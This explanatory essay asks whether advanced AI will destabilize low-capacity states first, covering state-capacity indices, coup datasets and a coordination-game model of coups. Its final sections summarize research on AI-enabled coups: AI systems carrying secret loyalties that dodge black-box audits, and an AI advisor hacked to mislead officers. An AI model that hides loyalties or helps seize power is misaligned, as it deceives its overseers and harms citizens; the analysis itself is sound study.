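# Why low-capacity states may be most exposed to destabilization by advanced AI

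## State capacity, destabilization and the claim to be tested

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, including its ability to tax, keep order and administer its territory. It varies enormously between governments. Some researchers argue that advanced AI will destabilize low-capacity states before it destabilizes strong ones. They point to these states' fragile institutions, weak cyber defences and reliance on foreign companies to run government computer systems.

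Destabilization means that a government loses its effective authority. Soldiers may overthrow it, its services may stop working, or it may lose control of territory or essential systems. A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. In infrastructure capture, which is less visible, someone gains control of a system the government depends on, such as a payment network, and can then block it, monitor it or use it to extort the government. The other threats usually listed are cyberattacks and influence operations (coordinated efforts to shift opinion while hiding who is behind them). The few cases in which AI played a real part are recent, so most of the usable evidence comes from coups and hacks carried out without it.

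### What state capacity is and how to measure it

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power that people conflate. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without negotiating with anyone outside the state. Infrastructural power is the ability "to implement logistically political decisions throughout the realm". Mann's example of despotic power is the Red Queen (strictly, Lewis Carroll's Queen of Hearts), who can have anyone nearby beheaded but has trouble reaching people once they are out of her sight. The leaders of a modern democracy, by contrast, cannot have people killed at will, but they can tax wages at source and enforce a decision almost anywhere in the country within the day.

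Crossing these two kinds of power gives Mann four types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal | Bureaucratic (today's capitalist democracies) |
| High despotic power | Imperial | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

State capacity corresponds to the infrastructural side. A low-capacity state can therefore have a timid ruler or a fearsome one, as long as the ruler's orders are carried out less reliably farther from the capital.

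Mann lists some of the techniques that have extended the reach of states: a central division of labour, literacy, coinage and standard weights, and fast transport and communication. In Mann's account, societies as a whole acquire these techniques, so none belongs to the state alone. The same is true of mobile networks and AI, which a government's rivals can also use. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), an article about the United States, raises the possibility that a state's infrastructural power comes to serve despotic ends, especially in wartime.

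The political scientists Jonathan Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, turned the idea into a number. They divide capacity into three parts. Coercive capacity is the force to contain threats across the territory. Extractive capacity is the ability to raise revenue, which takes records, trustworthy collectors and some means of making people pay. Administrative capacity covers making policy, delivering services and regulating commerce. Nobody can observe any of this directly, so Hanson and Sigman infer it from 21 indicators, among them tax revenue as a share of GDP, the frequency of censuses, expert ratings of the bureaucracy and the share of territory the government controls. Their model is

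$$x_{kit} = c_k + \lambda_k y_{it} + \varepsilon_{ki}$$

where $x_{kit}$ is indicator *k* for country *i* in year *t*, $y_{it}$ is the country's unobserved capacity that year, $\lambda_k$ is how strongly the indicator moves with capacity, $c_k$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_{ki}$ is error.

Hanson and Sigman also tried to estimate two or three separate capacities, but only the single-capacity model consistently produced stable estimates. Coercion, taxation and administration are therefore hard to separate in the data, and the index cannot identify a state with a strong army but no working civil service. The size of a country's security forces is a poor guide to its capacity. The number of police officers per thousand people has a correlation of just 0.03 with the index, and the number of soldiers 0.26, while the quality of a country's official statistics reaches 0.83. Hanson and Sigman suggest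 that weak or embattled rulers may hire more security forces because they are weak.

One of their checks uses an earlier experiment in which economists mailed ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and counted how many came back. With income per head held constant, each extra point on the capacity index (which runs from −2.31 to 2.96) was associated with about 21 percentage points more letters returned, and with their return 69 days sooner. In a similar test, more capable states also had more developed digital government. Low-capacity states therefore tend to have fewer online services to attack, which complicates the claim.

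The index covers 177 countries but, as Our World in Data's *State Capacity Index* (2023) records, it stops in 2015, well before any of the AI systems at issue. A rival index, which Marginal Revolution's *An index for state capacity* (2022) describes, covers more countries and years by relying on a single source, the Varieties of Democracy dataset. The first index also includes control of territory among its 21 indicators, so a government's score falls when it loses a province. Testing whether low capacity leads to destabilization therefore requires scores from before the event.

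### Poverty, autocracy and fragility

Poor states often have low capacity. Hanson and Sigman report a correlation of 0.79 between their index of state capacity and the logarithm of GDP per head, so income accounts for roughly three-fifths of the variation in capacity. Rwanda is an exception. RCPSG's *Low/Lower-Middle Income Economy Countries* (2025), a Glasgow medical college's copy of the World Bank's classification, lists it as a low-income economy, and the BTI, a German survey of governance, describes high poverty and a small resource base. Yet Rwanda High Commission in Kenya's *Rwanda ranked second in Africa on 2025 Good Governance Index* reports that the country ranked 59th of 120 on an index of government capability, behind only Mauritius in Africa. The Rwandan government has an interest in advertising that result. But Hanson and Sigman, who do not, also put Rwanda among the countries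 whose capacity rose most between 1975 and 2015, and oil-rich Kuwait among those whose capacity fell most.

State capacity is also distinct from autocracy, because it concerns whether decisions are carried out rather than who makes them. Singapore, where one party has governed since independence, has one of the 25 highest scores on Hanson and Sigman's capacity index. They take this as a sign that they have not inadvertently measured democracy.

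"Fragility" is the term most likely to cause problems here. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, defines it as exposure to risk combined with insufficient ability to cope. By this definition, its *States of Fragility* (2025) rates 61 of 177 countries and territories, home to a quarter of the world's people, as highly or extremely fragile. The definition is sensible for planning aid, but it can't be used to test whether weak states are more exposed, because it already includes exposure.

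Ukraine shows that a state can be in conflict without having low capacity. The World Bank's *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations* includes it under "conflict", alongside Somalia and South Sudan, though Ukraine's government has kept taxing, conscripting and running services through years of invasion. Tuvalu, a Pacific microstate at peace, is on the same list under institutional and social fragility. The Bank has since separated the two problems. According to the World Bank's *Fragility, Conflict, and Violence* (2026), one list now holds the 24 countries where at least a fifth of the population lives in areas with elevated conflict deaths, and another holds countries eligible for its concessional loans that score below 3.0 on its rating of policies and institutions. A country can be on both. The Bank made the change because conflict now affects countries at all income levels,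 through coups and organized crime as well as war, according to its strategy document (World Bank, 2026). Only the institutional list comes close to measuring low capacity, and it leaves out countries too rich to qualify for the loans.

### Advanced AI and who holds it

Advanced AI here means the strongest general-purpose systems of 2026 and their expected successors. Given a goal, such a system can make plans, write and run software, use other programs and work through a long task with little supervision. Four uses can affect a government's hold on power: finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, producing persuasive text and speech in large quantities, searching a whole population's communications, and doing office work for which a ministry or a group plotting against the government would otherwise need staff. These capabilities have developed quickly. In *Why Global South Countries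 Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) cited an agent that had ordered a pizza by telephone as an example of what was already possible, and expected systems that could pursue long-term goals largely on their own within five to ten years.

Nearly all frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are American or Chinese. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* describes how a few countries and firms hold most of the computing power, data and talent. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. This matters for both attack and defence because a frontier developer can refuse a customer or close an account, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

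### The claim and its reasons

Abungu and colleagues wrote their paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. They argue that AI able to match or outdo people at economically valuable work will hit hardest in those countries of the Global South with long-standing vulnerabilities. They list five:

- weak state institutions
- economies that depend on labour-intensive manufacturing for export
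- armed conflict that keeps recurring
- high trust in technology
- cultures that already hold a subordinate place in the world

From these they derive six dangers: a harsher economy, more damaging wars, more lasting authoritarian rule, manipulation on a new scale, deeper cultural subordination, and mass death if developers fail to make AI follow human values.

The part of the argument about government depends mainly on weak institutions. Many of these countries lack data protection laws or fail to enforce the ones they have. Civil society groups are short of money, or the government has co-opted them. The courts where citizens might challenge surveillance are often corrupt. As of late 2024, Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI, and they expected little change while expertise and money stayed scarce.

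On armed conflict, they respond to the reasonable objection that fighters in poor countries will not be able to get the technology by arguing that foreign patrons will supply it. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates already face accusations of arming the factions in Sudan, including with drones. Commercial systems also spread into military use, and prices fall. The case for manipulation is weaker, resting on lower levels of schooling and on surveys in which people in Brazil, India, China and South Africa trusted AI more than people in rich countries did. Trusting AI as a product is different from believing a forged broadcast, and the literacy figure they quote for sub-Saharan Africa (66%, against 89% worldwide) comes from the website of a safari company's foundation.

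Only part of the paper's argument is about destabilization. Lost export jobs and cultural subordination are serious harms, but a government can survive both. The argument about authoritarian rule even implies more stability, since surveillance that strengthens a regime makes its overthrow less likely. The "Global South" is also a very loose proxy for low state capacity. Abungu and colleagues count more than 130 countries in it, leaving out only China, Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore, so Chile and Somalia fall into the same category. Their evidence is political history, opinion surveys and expert forecasts, and they do not compare how strong and weak states fare under the same kind of attack.

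Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that a state weakened by long conflict may run short of competent officials and hand intelligence work, coordination and even decisions to AI systems. A faulty or disloyal system would then have more power than it would elsewhere. They call this plausible but dependent on context, and note that the effect could reverse if AI supports human officials instead of replacing them. In an AI-enabled coup, AI does work that would otherwise need many willing people. Other writers expect such coups to happen first in developing countries.

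### A formula for exposure

"More exposed" can mean that a state suffers more attacks, that more of them get through, or that it copes worse afterwards. It helps to write these down as separate terms:

exposure = attempts per year × chance of technical success × chance that success costs the government its authority

The result is the expected number of destabilizations per year. Technical success means the attackers do what they set out to do, such as shutting down a tax system or seizing a broadcaster. Whether the government then loses its authority is a separate question and often matters more.

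Kempkey and colleagues use a similar formula for catastrophic terrorism, multiplying attempt rate, success rate and severity. Severity measures how bad an attack is, whereas the last term here is a probability. They offer the formula as a way to find which terms matter most and warn against reading precision into it. When they judge that a term is likely to rise, they mean only the direction of change, and every judgment assumes that the actors in question obtain capable AI. The same cautions apply to exposure.

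As an example with invented numbers, suppose a strong state faces 100 attempts a year, of which 2% succeed technically, and 1% of those successes bring down the government. Its exposure is 100 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02, or one destabilization every fifty years. A weak state faces only 20 attempts a year, but 10% succeed, and 10% of those successes bring down the government. Its exposure is 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2, or one destabilization every five years. The weak state is ten times as exposed, although it faces a fifth as many attempts. Because both states suffer two technically successful attacks a year, counting incidents alone would make them look equally exposed. The difference in exposure comes entirely from how often a successful attack brings down the government.

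Now add AI, still with invented numbers:

| Effect of AI | Strong state | Weak state | Weak ÷ strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Attempts triple in both states | 0.06 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Chance of technical success doubles in the weak state only | 0.02 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Every attempt succeeds technically in both states | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If AI multiplies attempts equally everywhere, both governments are in more danger, but the ratio between their risks stays at ten. The weak state's risk rises more in absolute terms (by 0.4 a year, against 0.04 for the strong state), which may be reason enough to worry about it first. But AI would make weak states *relatively* more exposed than they already were only if its effects were uneven, for example if it brought them more new attackers or gave other states better AI defences.

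AI can also increase the risk proportionally more for the strong state, as the last row shows. If an attacking technology defeated every defence, an attack's chance of success would rise fiftyfold against the strong state, from 2%, but only tenfold against the weak state, from 10%. The terms also affect each other, because attackers choose their targets. Some will go where they expect to succeed and others where there is most to steal or disrupt, and a ministry that keeps its records on paper has little for a hacker to attack. If AI makes attacks cheap enough, people who never bothered with small, poor targets may start to, and the 20 attempts against the weak state would then grow faster than the 100 against the strong state.

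## Why coups succeed, and why weak states have more of them

Coups are the best-documented way in which governments suddenly lose their authority, and they simplify the exposure formula. A successful coup removes the government, so the last term (the chance that a successful attempt ends the government's authority) is close to one. Exposure to coups therefore depends mainly on how often people attempt them and how often they succeed. AI played no known part in any coup described here, so these cases are evidence about what made governments vulnerable before AI.

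### Counting coups

The definition of a coup given earlier comes from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). The word "overt" excludes plots and rumours, which governments sometimes invent to justify a crackdown. The plotters must also come from within the state, which excludes rebels, protesters and foreign armies. The definition therefore leaves out the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979 and the American raid that captured Venezuela's president in January 2026. It includes the overthrow of Iran's prime minister in 1953 because Iranians carried it out, even if the CIA helped. Powell and Thyne also excluded 52 self-coups, since a leader cannot unseat himself.

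Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 therefore failed. Powell and Thyne concede that the seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but judging success by whether the plotters got the government they wanted would require knowing their aims.

They built the dataset by merging 14 earlier lists and checking the doubtful entries against news archives. About 800 alleged coups did not survive. For 171 of these they could find no evidence that anything had happened, in 167 nobody had openly moved against the leader, and 153 were insurgent fighting. They kept 457 attempts:

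| Region | Attempts, 1950–2010 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |
| World | 457 | 49.7% |

Success rates hardly vary. Europe looks different, but its figure rests on four successes in twelve attempts. The regions differ far more in how many attempts they have had, so if weak states are more exposed to coups, the first term of the formula probably accounts for most of it. (Regions are a crude stand-in for state capacity, of course.)

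*When Coups Win*, an economics working paper by Capozza, suggests this is because plotters wait until their chances of success justify the risk of execution. The success rate then reflects the odds plotters will accept and reveals little about the governments they attack. A government that becomes easier to overthrow will face more attempts, because more potential plotters find the risk worth taking, but the share that succeed need not change. The model is theoretical, and other explanations would fit the same figures. For example, weak governments may have weak and divided armies, which are bad at both defending a president and removing one.

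Later counts change the totals but not the success rate. *Coups and regimes*, a personal research page that uses the Powell and Thyne data, lists 491 attempts and 245 successes since 1950 over more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about one attempt for every 25 country-years. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) also put the total at more than 490. The total will change again, as Powell and Thyne have provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 to their live dataset page and announced "substantial revisions" there.

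Another registry, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed ones and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. It covers a longer period than the other dataset, defines coups differently and includes nearly 80% more of them, but the success rate is still only 54%.

The countries with the most coup attempts are not all among the world's weakest states. *Coups and regimes* puts Bolivia first with 23, followed by Argentina with 20 and Sudan with 17. Thailand has had 12, eight of them successful, and Venezuela has had 13, all of which failed. Argentina, Thailand and Venezuela have been middle-income countries with large civil services for much of this period. Their armies repeatedly intervened in politics, which is a different problem from a state being unable to collect taxes or run a province.

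### Africa since 2020

Coups have become rarer worldwide since the mid-1960s, when they peaked at twelve successes in both 1963 and 1966. Africa is the recent exception. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* lists eleven military takeovers there between 2020 and 2025: two each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and one each in Chad, Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. Five other attempts failed over the same period, the last in Benin in December 2025.

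The 2026 attempt in Niger also failed, which makes eleven successes in seventeen attempts, or 65%. This is weak evidence that African governments have become easier to topple, since a fair coin would come up heads at least eleven times in seventeen tosses about one time in six. The number of failures also depends heavily on how an attempt is defined. A rebel offensive in Mali, under way since April 2026, threatens the junta there more seriously than most coup attempts would, but it isn't counted because the attackers come from outside the state.

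*Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) reports 111 successful African coups and 112 "attempts" since 1950, which makes sense only if the 112 are failures. The total would then be 223, which is 54 more than in the 2011 article, although the world total has grown by only about 34. The two African figures almost certainly cover different sets of countries, so subtracting one from the other would not give a reliable recent trend.

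The aftermath of coups has changed more clearly. Yekple and Mitkov cite research by Powell and a colleague in which the median coup leader between 2002 and 2020 held power for 22 days before handing it over. Coup leaders since 2020 have stayed in power. Those in Chad and Gabon held elections that confirmed them in office, and as of March 2026 none of the other coups had led back to civilian rule. Guinea-Bissau's army seized power on 26 November 2025, stopped the announcement of election results and promised a one-year transition. allAfrica's *Un an après le putsch, la transition militaire s'éternise* (2026) reports that a year later the generals were still in charge and political parties faced repression.

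The UN Development Programme (UNDP 2026) sorts the causes of the 2025 events in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin into structural conditions, shorter-term political dynamics and immediate triggers. State capacity is a structural condition. It may help explain why some countries are always at risk of coups, but it can't explain why the soldiers acted when they did.

### A coup as a coordination game

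When a coup begins, most of the army has not yet taken a side. Singh (2017), in *Seizing Power*, argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer does best by doing what the others do, rather than a battle that the stronger side wins or an election in which officers back the side they prefer. Officers struggle to tell whether a coup is winning, and, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* summarizes the argument, picking the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Each officer therefore tries to guess what the rest will do, and one who despises the plotters may join them because he expects everyone else to.

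Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an officer who joins gets 10 if the coup succeeds (a promotion, say) and −30 if it fails (prison or a firing squad). An officer who stays loyal gets −10 if the coup succeeds, because the new rulers dismiss him, and 0 if it fails. If he believes the chance of success is *p*, his expected payoffs are

$$\text{join} = 10p - 30(1-p) = 40p - 30, \qquad \text{stay loyal} = -10p$$

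Joining is better when $40p - 30 > -10p$, that is, when *p* is above 0.6.

| Believed chance of success | Joining | Staying loyal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | −5 | Stay loyal |
| 60% | −6 | −6 | Either |
| 70% | −2 | −7 | Join |

A signal that raises his belief from 50% to 70% therefore makes him switch sides. Joining still has a negative expected payoff at 70%, and he would still rather nobody had started the coup, but staying loyal is now worse than joining.

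Now suppose that every officer faces the same payoffs and that the coup's chance of success equals the share of officers who join. If they all expect half of their colleagues to join, they all stay loyal and the coup fails. If they all expect 70% to join, they all join and it succeeds. The army has the same weapons and opinions in both cases, so the officers' expectations determine the outcome, which is more lopsided than they expected.

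This is why plotters go for the broadcaster. A hundred private messages to a hundred officers would tell each of them that a coup was under way, but leave each wondering what the other 99 had heard. A broadcast reaches all of them at once, and all of them know that it has. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes how much Singh's argument owes to Michael Chwe's work on it. Control of the station is itself informative too, because a government that still had the upper hand would presumably have kept the plotters out. (A forged broadcast might have some of the same effect, which is one reason AI-made audio and video matter here.)

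In Niger's failed coup, the mutineers first attacked an air base at the capital's airport and then moved toward the presidential palace and the national broadcaster, according to *Niger Retakes Military Base After Failed Coup Attempt* (2026). State television went off the air for just over an hour and came back at about ten in the morning, according to Ehigiator's *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (2026). It then broadcast the defence minister's statement. Later it showed captured soldiers live, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026). Any officer still waiting to see who would win could conclude that the coup was failing, and could assume that his colleagues were concluding the same.

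Rank matters for the same reason. Singh finds that a coup's chance of success depends on whether it begins among top commanders, in the middle ranks or at the bottom of the army, and that coups from the top succeed much more often. A chief of staff can summon the other commanders, who are used to obeying him, and present the takeover as settled. A colonel has some troops but needs the radio to reach the rest. Junior soldiers must first mutiny against their own officers, which warns the government before they have a takeover to announce.

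Niger has had coup attempts from both the top and the lower ranks of its military. In 2023 Abdourahamane Tchiani, then commander of the presidential guard, overthrew the president. An attempt against Tchiani in August 2026, involving junior officers and frontline soldiers, failed even though the mutineers outnumbered the presidential guard.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because Russian troops, with air support, helped the guard in 2026. A battle in which one side had a powerful ally would explain the result about as well as a coordination game. Singh's case rests on broader evidence, including 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews that Singh did with participants. Interviews can reveal what officers believed at the time, which no dataset records, but people who switched sides halfway through have reasons to say afterwards that the outcome was already obvious.

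The game also suggests how low state capacity could encourage coups. The 60% threshold depends on the government's ability to find and punish people who back a failed coup. If a weak government lets most of them flee across the border or has to buy them off, the payoff from backing a failed coup might be −10 instead of −30. Joining is then worth $20p - 10$, which is better than staying loyal whenever *p* exceeds one-third. An officer who thinks the coup has an even chance would stay loyal under the stronger government but join under the weaker one. Plotters who know this can start a coup with less support.

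### Poverty, past coups and failing institutions

The best-known statistical study of where coups happen is John Londregan and Keith Poole's *Poverty, the coup trap, and the seizure of executive power* (1990). It covers 121 countries between 1950 and 1982 and models coups and economic growth together, because a bad economy may provoke a coup and a coup may damage the economy. Poor countries were much more prone to coups. A country that had had one coup was also more likely to have another, which Londregan and Poole called the coup trap. They aimed to explain the coups in their sample rather than forecast new ones, so the study has no predictions to judge.

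Londregan and Poole relied on an older political handbook that, as Powell and Thyne point out, counts irregular changes of leader by groups outside the government as well as inside it. Of the 584 events Powell and Thyne took from that handbook, 276 did not meet their definition of a coup, and about a fifth of those 276 were rebel or insurgent fighting. Poor countries have more civil wars, so some of the apparent link between poverty and coups could be a link between poverty and war. The size of this effect depends on which of the handbook's events Londregan and Poole used.

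Madagascar and Niger are both examples of this trap. In 2009 an elite Malagasy army unit helped bring Andry Rajoelina to power, and in October 2025 the same unit sided with protesters and drove him out, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem*. In Niger, Tchiani justified the 2023 coup by citing the old government's failure against jihadist insurgents. Casualties then rose, and the soldiers who bore them turned on him. The coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou, writing in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), calls this a feedback loop in which juntas concentrate power and fail to improve security, and discontent grows inside the army that keeps them in office.

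*Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a recent project by master's students at the London School of Economics, seems to contradict Londregan and Poole on poverty. It covers 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. The students used one model to rank the factors that contribute most to a country's risk, and another to compare each country with past cases that had similar political and economic conditions. GDP growth, inflation and poverty were weak predictors by themselves. The strongest predictor was military influence in government, which was more than six times as important as the next variable. A coup in the previous five years added about ten percentage points to the predicted risk, so the coup trap appears in this study too.

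Their preferred explanation is that economic trouble leads to coups mainly by weakening institutions and state capacity. A government that loses revenue can no longer pay its soldiers or keep powerful people content, which leaves it vulnerable. Rising poverty did go together with significantly higher coup risk in one setting, regimes between democracy and outright autocracy.

On this reading the two studies are compatible, because they answer different questions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly risk of a coup is 10% wherever institutions have broken down and 2% wherever they work, regardless of income, and that institutions have broken down in 60% of poor states and 10% of rich ones. The average risk is then 6.8% in poor states and 2.8% in rich ones. A comparison by income alone would correctly show that poor states face more than twice the risk, and one that also accounted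 for the condition of institutions would correctly show that income adds nothing.

That reconciliation is plausible, but neither study establishes it. Researchers would need to show, using a measure like Hanson and Sigman's index, that capacity fell before the coups occurred. The LSE study's strongest predictor, military influence in government, is also very close to what it predicts. It is high almost by definition where soldiers have recently taken power, so it partly records past coups. The study also found that stronger judicial checks on the leader went with *higher* coup risk, which is a reason to be cautious about its other results. The students suggest that rulers use the courts as weapons. That may be so, but variables that overlap this much can also produce odd results.

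The study gives examples but no overall figure for accuracy. Nine of the ten past cases most similar to Burkina Faso in 2022 ended in coups, and Burkina Faso had two that year. The models entirely missed the attack on the US Capitol in 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings in 2023. They gave Haiti a score of about 0.3 in 2024. The students call this relatively low but unusually high for Haiti, and say a coup followed within weeks. If they mean the gang uprising that forced out the prime minister that spring, it would not be a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition. It is also strange to call 0.3 low, since as a yearly probability it would be about seven times the worldwide average. The scores therefore seem better suited to ranking countries than to estimating their chances of a coup.

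Accuracy figures can mislead because coup attempts are rare. They occur in roughly 4% of country-years, so a model that always predicts no coup is right about 96% of the time. Over 1,000 country-years, a model that catches 80% of attempts and raises a false alarm in 10% of quiet years would correctly flag 32 of the 40 country-years with an attempt and wrongly flag 96 of the other 960. Three-quarters of its warnings would be false. The students recommend using their models to choose which countries to examine more closely, which seems about right.

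Failing institutions may also lead to coups through public opinion. Yekple and Mitkov analyse surveys from 39 African countries in which two-thirds of people preferred democracy to any other system, yet 54% would accept a military takeover if elected leaders abused their power. They argue that people turn to soldiers when elections, courts and parliaments can't discipline a leader. In the game, an officer who expects public support will think a coup more likely to succeed. But the surveys measure what people say they would accept, not whether soldiers attempt coups.

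### Rival forces as protection

Rulers who fear their armies often set up a second armed force to check the first, such as a presidential guard, a militarized police or a militia under separate command. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin, in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), tested its effects with data on the security forces of 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. Counterbalancing made coup attempts more likely to fail but did not make them rarer overall, and the risk of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force.

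The first result fits the coordination game. Members of a separate force have their own commanders and barracks, so plotters in the army find it harder to sound them out or to command them once the coup begins. If the force resists, waiting officers see fighting instead of a finished takeover and lower their estimate of the plotters' chances. The added risk when the force is new comes from the army, whose officers see money and status going to a rival and have a reason to act before it is ready to fight.

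The exposure formula shows how creating a presidential guard can raise a ruler's risk at first and lower it later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government without a counterweight faces a 5% yearly chance of a coup attempt and half of attempts succeed, for an exposure of 2.5%. An established guard cuts the success rate to 30%, which lowers exposure to 1.5%. But in the year after the ruler creates the guard, the chance of an attempt doubles to 10%. The guard is only half trained, so 40% of attempts succeed and exposure is 4%. The guard therefore reduces the ruler's total exposure only from the third year. A secure leader can wait that long, but an insecure one, who has the most reason to want a guard, is the most likely to fall while building it.

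De Bruin's figures are averages, and a presidential guard can itself become the threat, as happened in Niger in 2023 and in Gabon a month later. Tchiani took power in Niger with the presidential guard and depended on it for survival in 2026, but it needed help. ABC News reported that the mutineers held out at the air base for hours until Russia's Africa Corps, which had perhaps 200 to 300 people in the country, intervened on the ground and from the air. In Benin, a coup attempt in December 2025 failed after regional forces and Nigeria's air force stepped in, according to ADF, a magazine on African military affairs. Foreign troops have an advantage as a counterweight because local plotters can't easily recruit them, but the troops answer to another government, and analysts expect the rescue in Niamey to deepen Niger's reliance on Russia.

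## How advanced AI changes who can stage a coup

Niger's 2026 mutiny depended on whether junior soldiers, the presidential guard and Russian troops were willing to fight. Plotters in an AI-enabled coup would need fewer people willing to fight.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research institute Forethought, is the fullest account of how advanced AI might change who can stage a coup. It considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and acknowledges that the AI of April 2025 fell far short of this. It describes three dangers: AI workforces loyal to one leader, loyalties hidden inside AI systems, and exclusive access to capabilities that would help in a coup. Its evidence is mostly reasoning about future systems, supported by the history of ordinary coups.

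### A workforce that obeys one person

Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out decrees, and any of them can stall, refuse or talk to a journalist. Forethought argues that a leader could replace them with AI systems that obey only that leader. This need not start as a plot. In one scenario, a head of state who is legally the commander-in-chief insists that robot soldiers follow presidential orders. The government rushes the purchase because of an international crisis, and nobody settles what the robots should do if an order is illegal.

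In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson cites a junta in Ghana that met so much discontent, and so little cooperation, that it gave way to a more democratic government. (He gives no date, but 1979 is probably the best fit. Another coup removed that elected government two years later.) A junta with enough capable AI could keep the ministries running without the people who refused to cooperate.

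*Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression*, a 2016 post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, suggested that rulers with autonomous weapons would no longer have to buy supporters. It also raised the objection that rulers need large bureaucracies, which weapons can't replace. AI that does office work weakens that objection, but only where the bureaucracy keeps its records on computers.

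A plotter could stage a coup without automating the whole army. In past coups, a few battalions have been enough when other units stayed out of the way. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a plotter would need the secret loyalty of only a tenth of a military's AI systems, provided that the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. In Singh's coordination game, plotters have to convince the waiting officers that the coup will succeed. With these AI systems, the designers would already have decided that most of the force would wait.

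Low-capacity states are probably a long way from having even that tenth. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have bought Turkish drones, but people still operate, arm and repair them, and a drone can't arrest a minister or hold a palace gate. A plotter still has to win over soldiers where they do nearly all the work.

A presidential guard protects a ruler against the army but can itself stage a coup, as Niger's did in 2023. An automated guard would appeal to a ruler because plotters could not bribe or frighten it. But the ruler would first have to survive the period when the army could see the new force coming, which De Bruin found dangerous with human guards. The ruler would also depend on whoever maintained the machines.

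A president who relies on imported AI also depends on its foreign developer. A model rented from a frontier developer follows the developer's rules before the president's, and the developer can close the account. An open-weight model avoids this because local technicians can run it on local machines and retrain it to obey the president. A few technicians would then control the AI, the president's most important force, so the president would have to worry about their loyalty instead.

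### Loyalties hidden in the system

An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its owner while working for someone else. It would replace the accomplices a plotter needs inside the army and ministries. Forethought thinks the person most likely to create one is an executive at a leading AI company who has already replaced its engineers with obedient AI. The executive could order these systems to build a secret loyalty into the next model, which could pass it on to its successors until a military bought one. A foreign government might also plant a secret loyalty. The loyalty could produce a coup only after the buyer had deployed the AI widely in its armed forces or administration.

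A government that imports its AI is badly placed to detect a hidden loyalty in it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small models that were secretly loyal to one politician. Black-box testing mostly missed the loyalty, even when the tester knew who the politician was. Checking the training data worked better, but foreign customers rarely see that data, and even open-weight releases usually omit it.

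In a government with little automation, ministry translation software with a secret loyalty seems unlikely to bring down a president. It would more likely leak documents or slant advice. One of Forethought's coup scenarios fits such a country because it needs no robots. In it, officers have come to rely on the same AI system for strategic advice, and the plotters hack it to advise every officer that the coup already has the army's support.

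In the earlier numerical example, an officer switched sides once he put the coup's chances above 60%, so false advice from an AI system might be enough to make him switch. But each officer would receive the advice privately, so it would not create common knowledge as a broadcast does, unless he knew that his colleagues were consulting the same system. He could also check the advice by telephoning a few of them.

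### Exclusive access to powerful AI

A small group with much better AI than everyone else could use it instead of recruiting strategists, hackers, propagandists and weapons engineers. Forethought expects access to the best AI to narrow as development costs rise and companies keep their most dangerous models to themselves. Senior executives or officials might then demand unrestricted use of those models, citing productivity or national security.

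Some uses of this access require very little existing automation. For example, a president could ask for advice on dividing the opposition or exploiting a gap in the constitution. Other uses require much more. Hackers can take over an army's robots only if it has some, and the secret mass production of drones that Forethought describes needs an industrial base of highly automated factories, which no low-capacity state has.

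In a country that imports its AI, the people with the best access may all be foreigners. A developer, or the government that regulates it, could favour the president, the opposition or an ambitious colonel. The advantage might not need to be large. A plotter facing a presidency that barely uses AI might benefit from an ordinary subscription, whereas one in Washington would need better AI than a well-equipped government and its many rivals. But the president's staff could buy the same subscription, so the advantage would last only if someone stopped them.

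### The case for developing countries coming first

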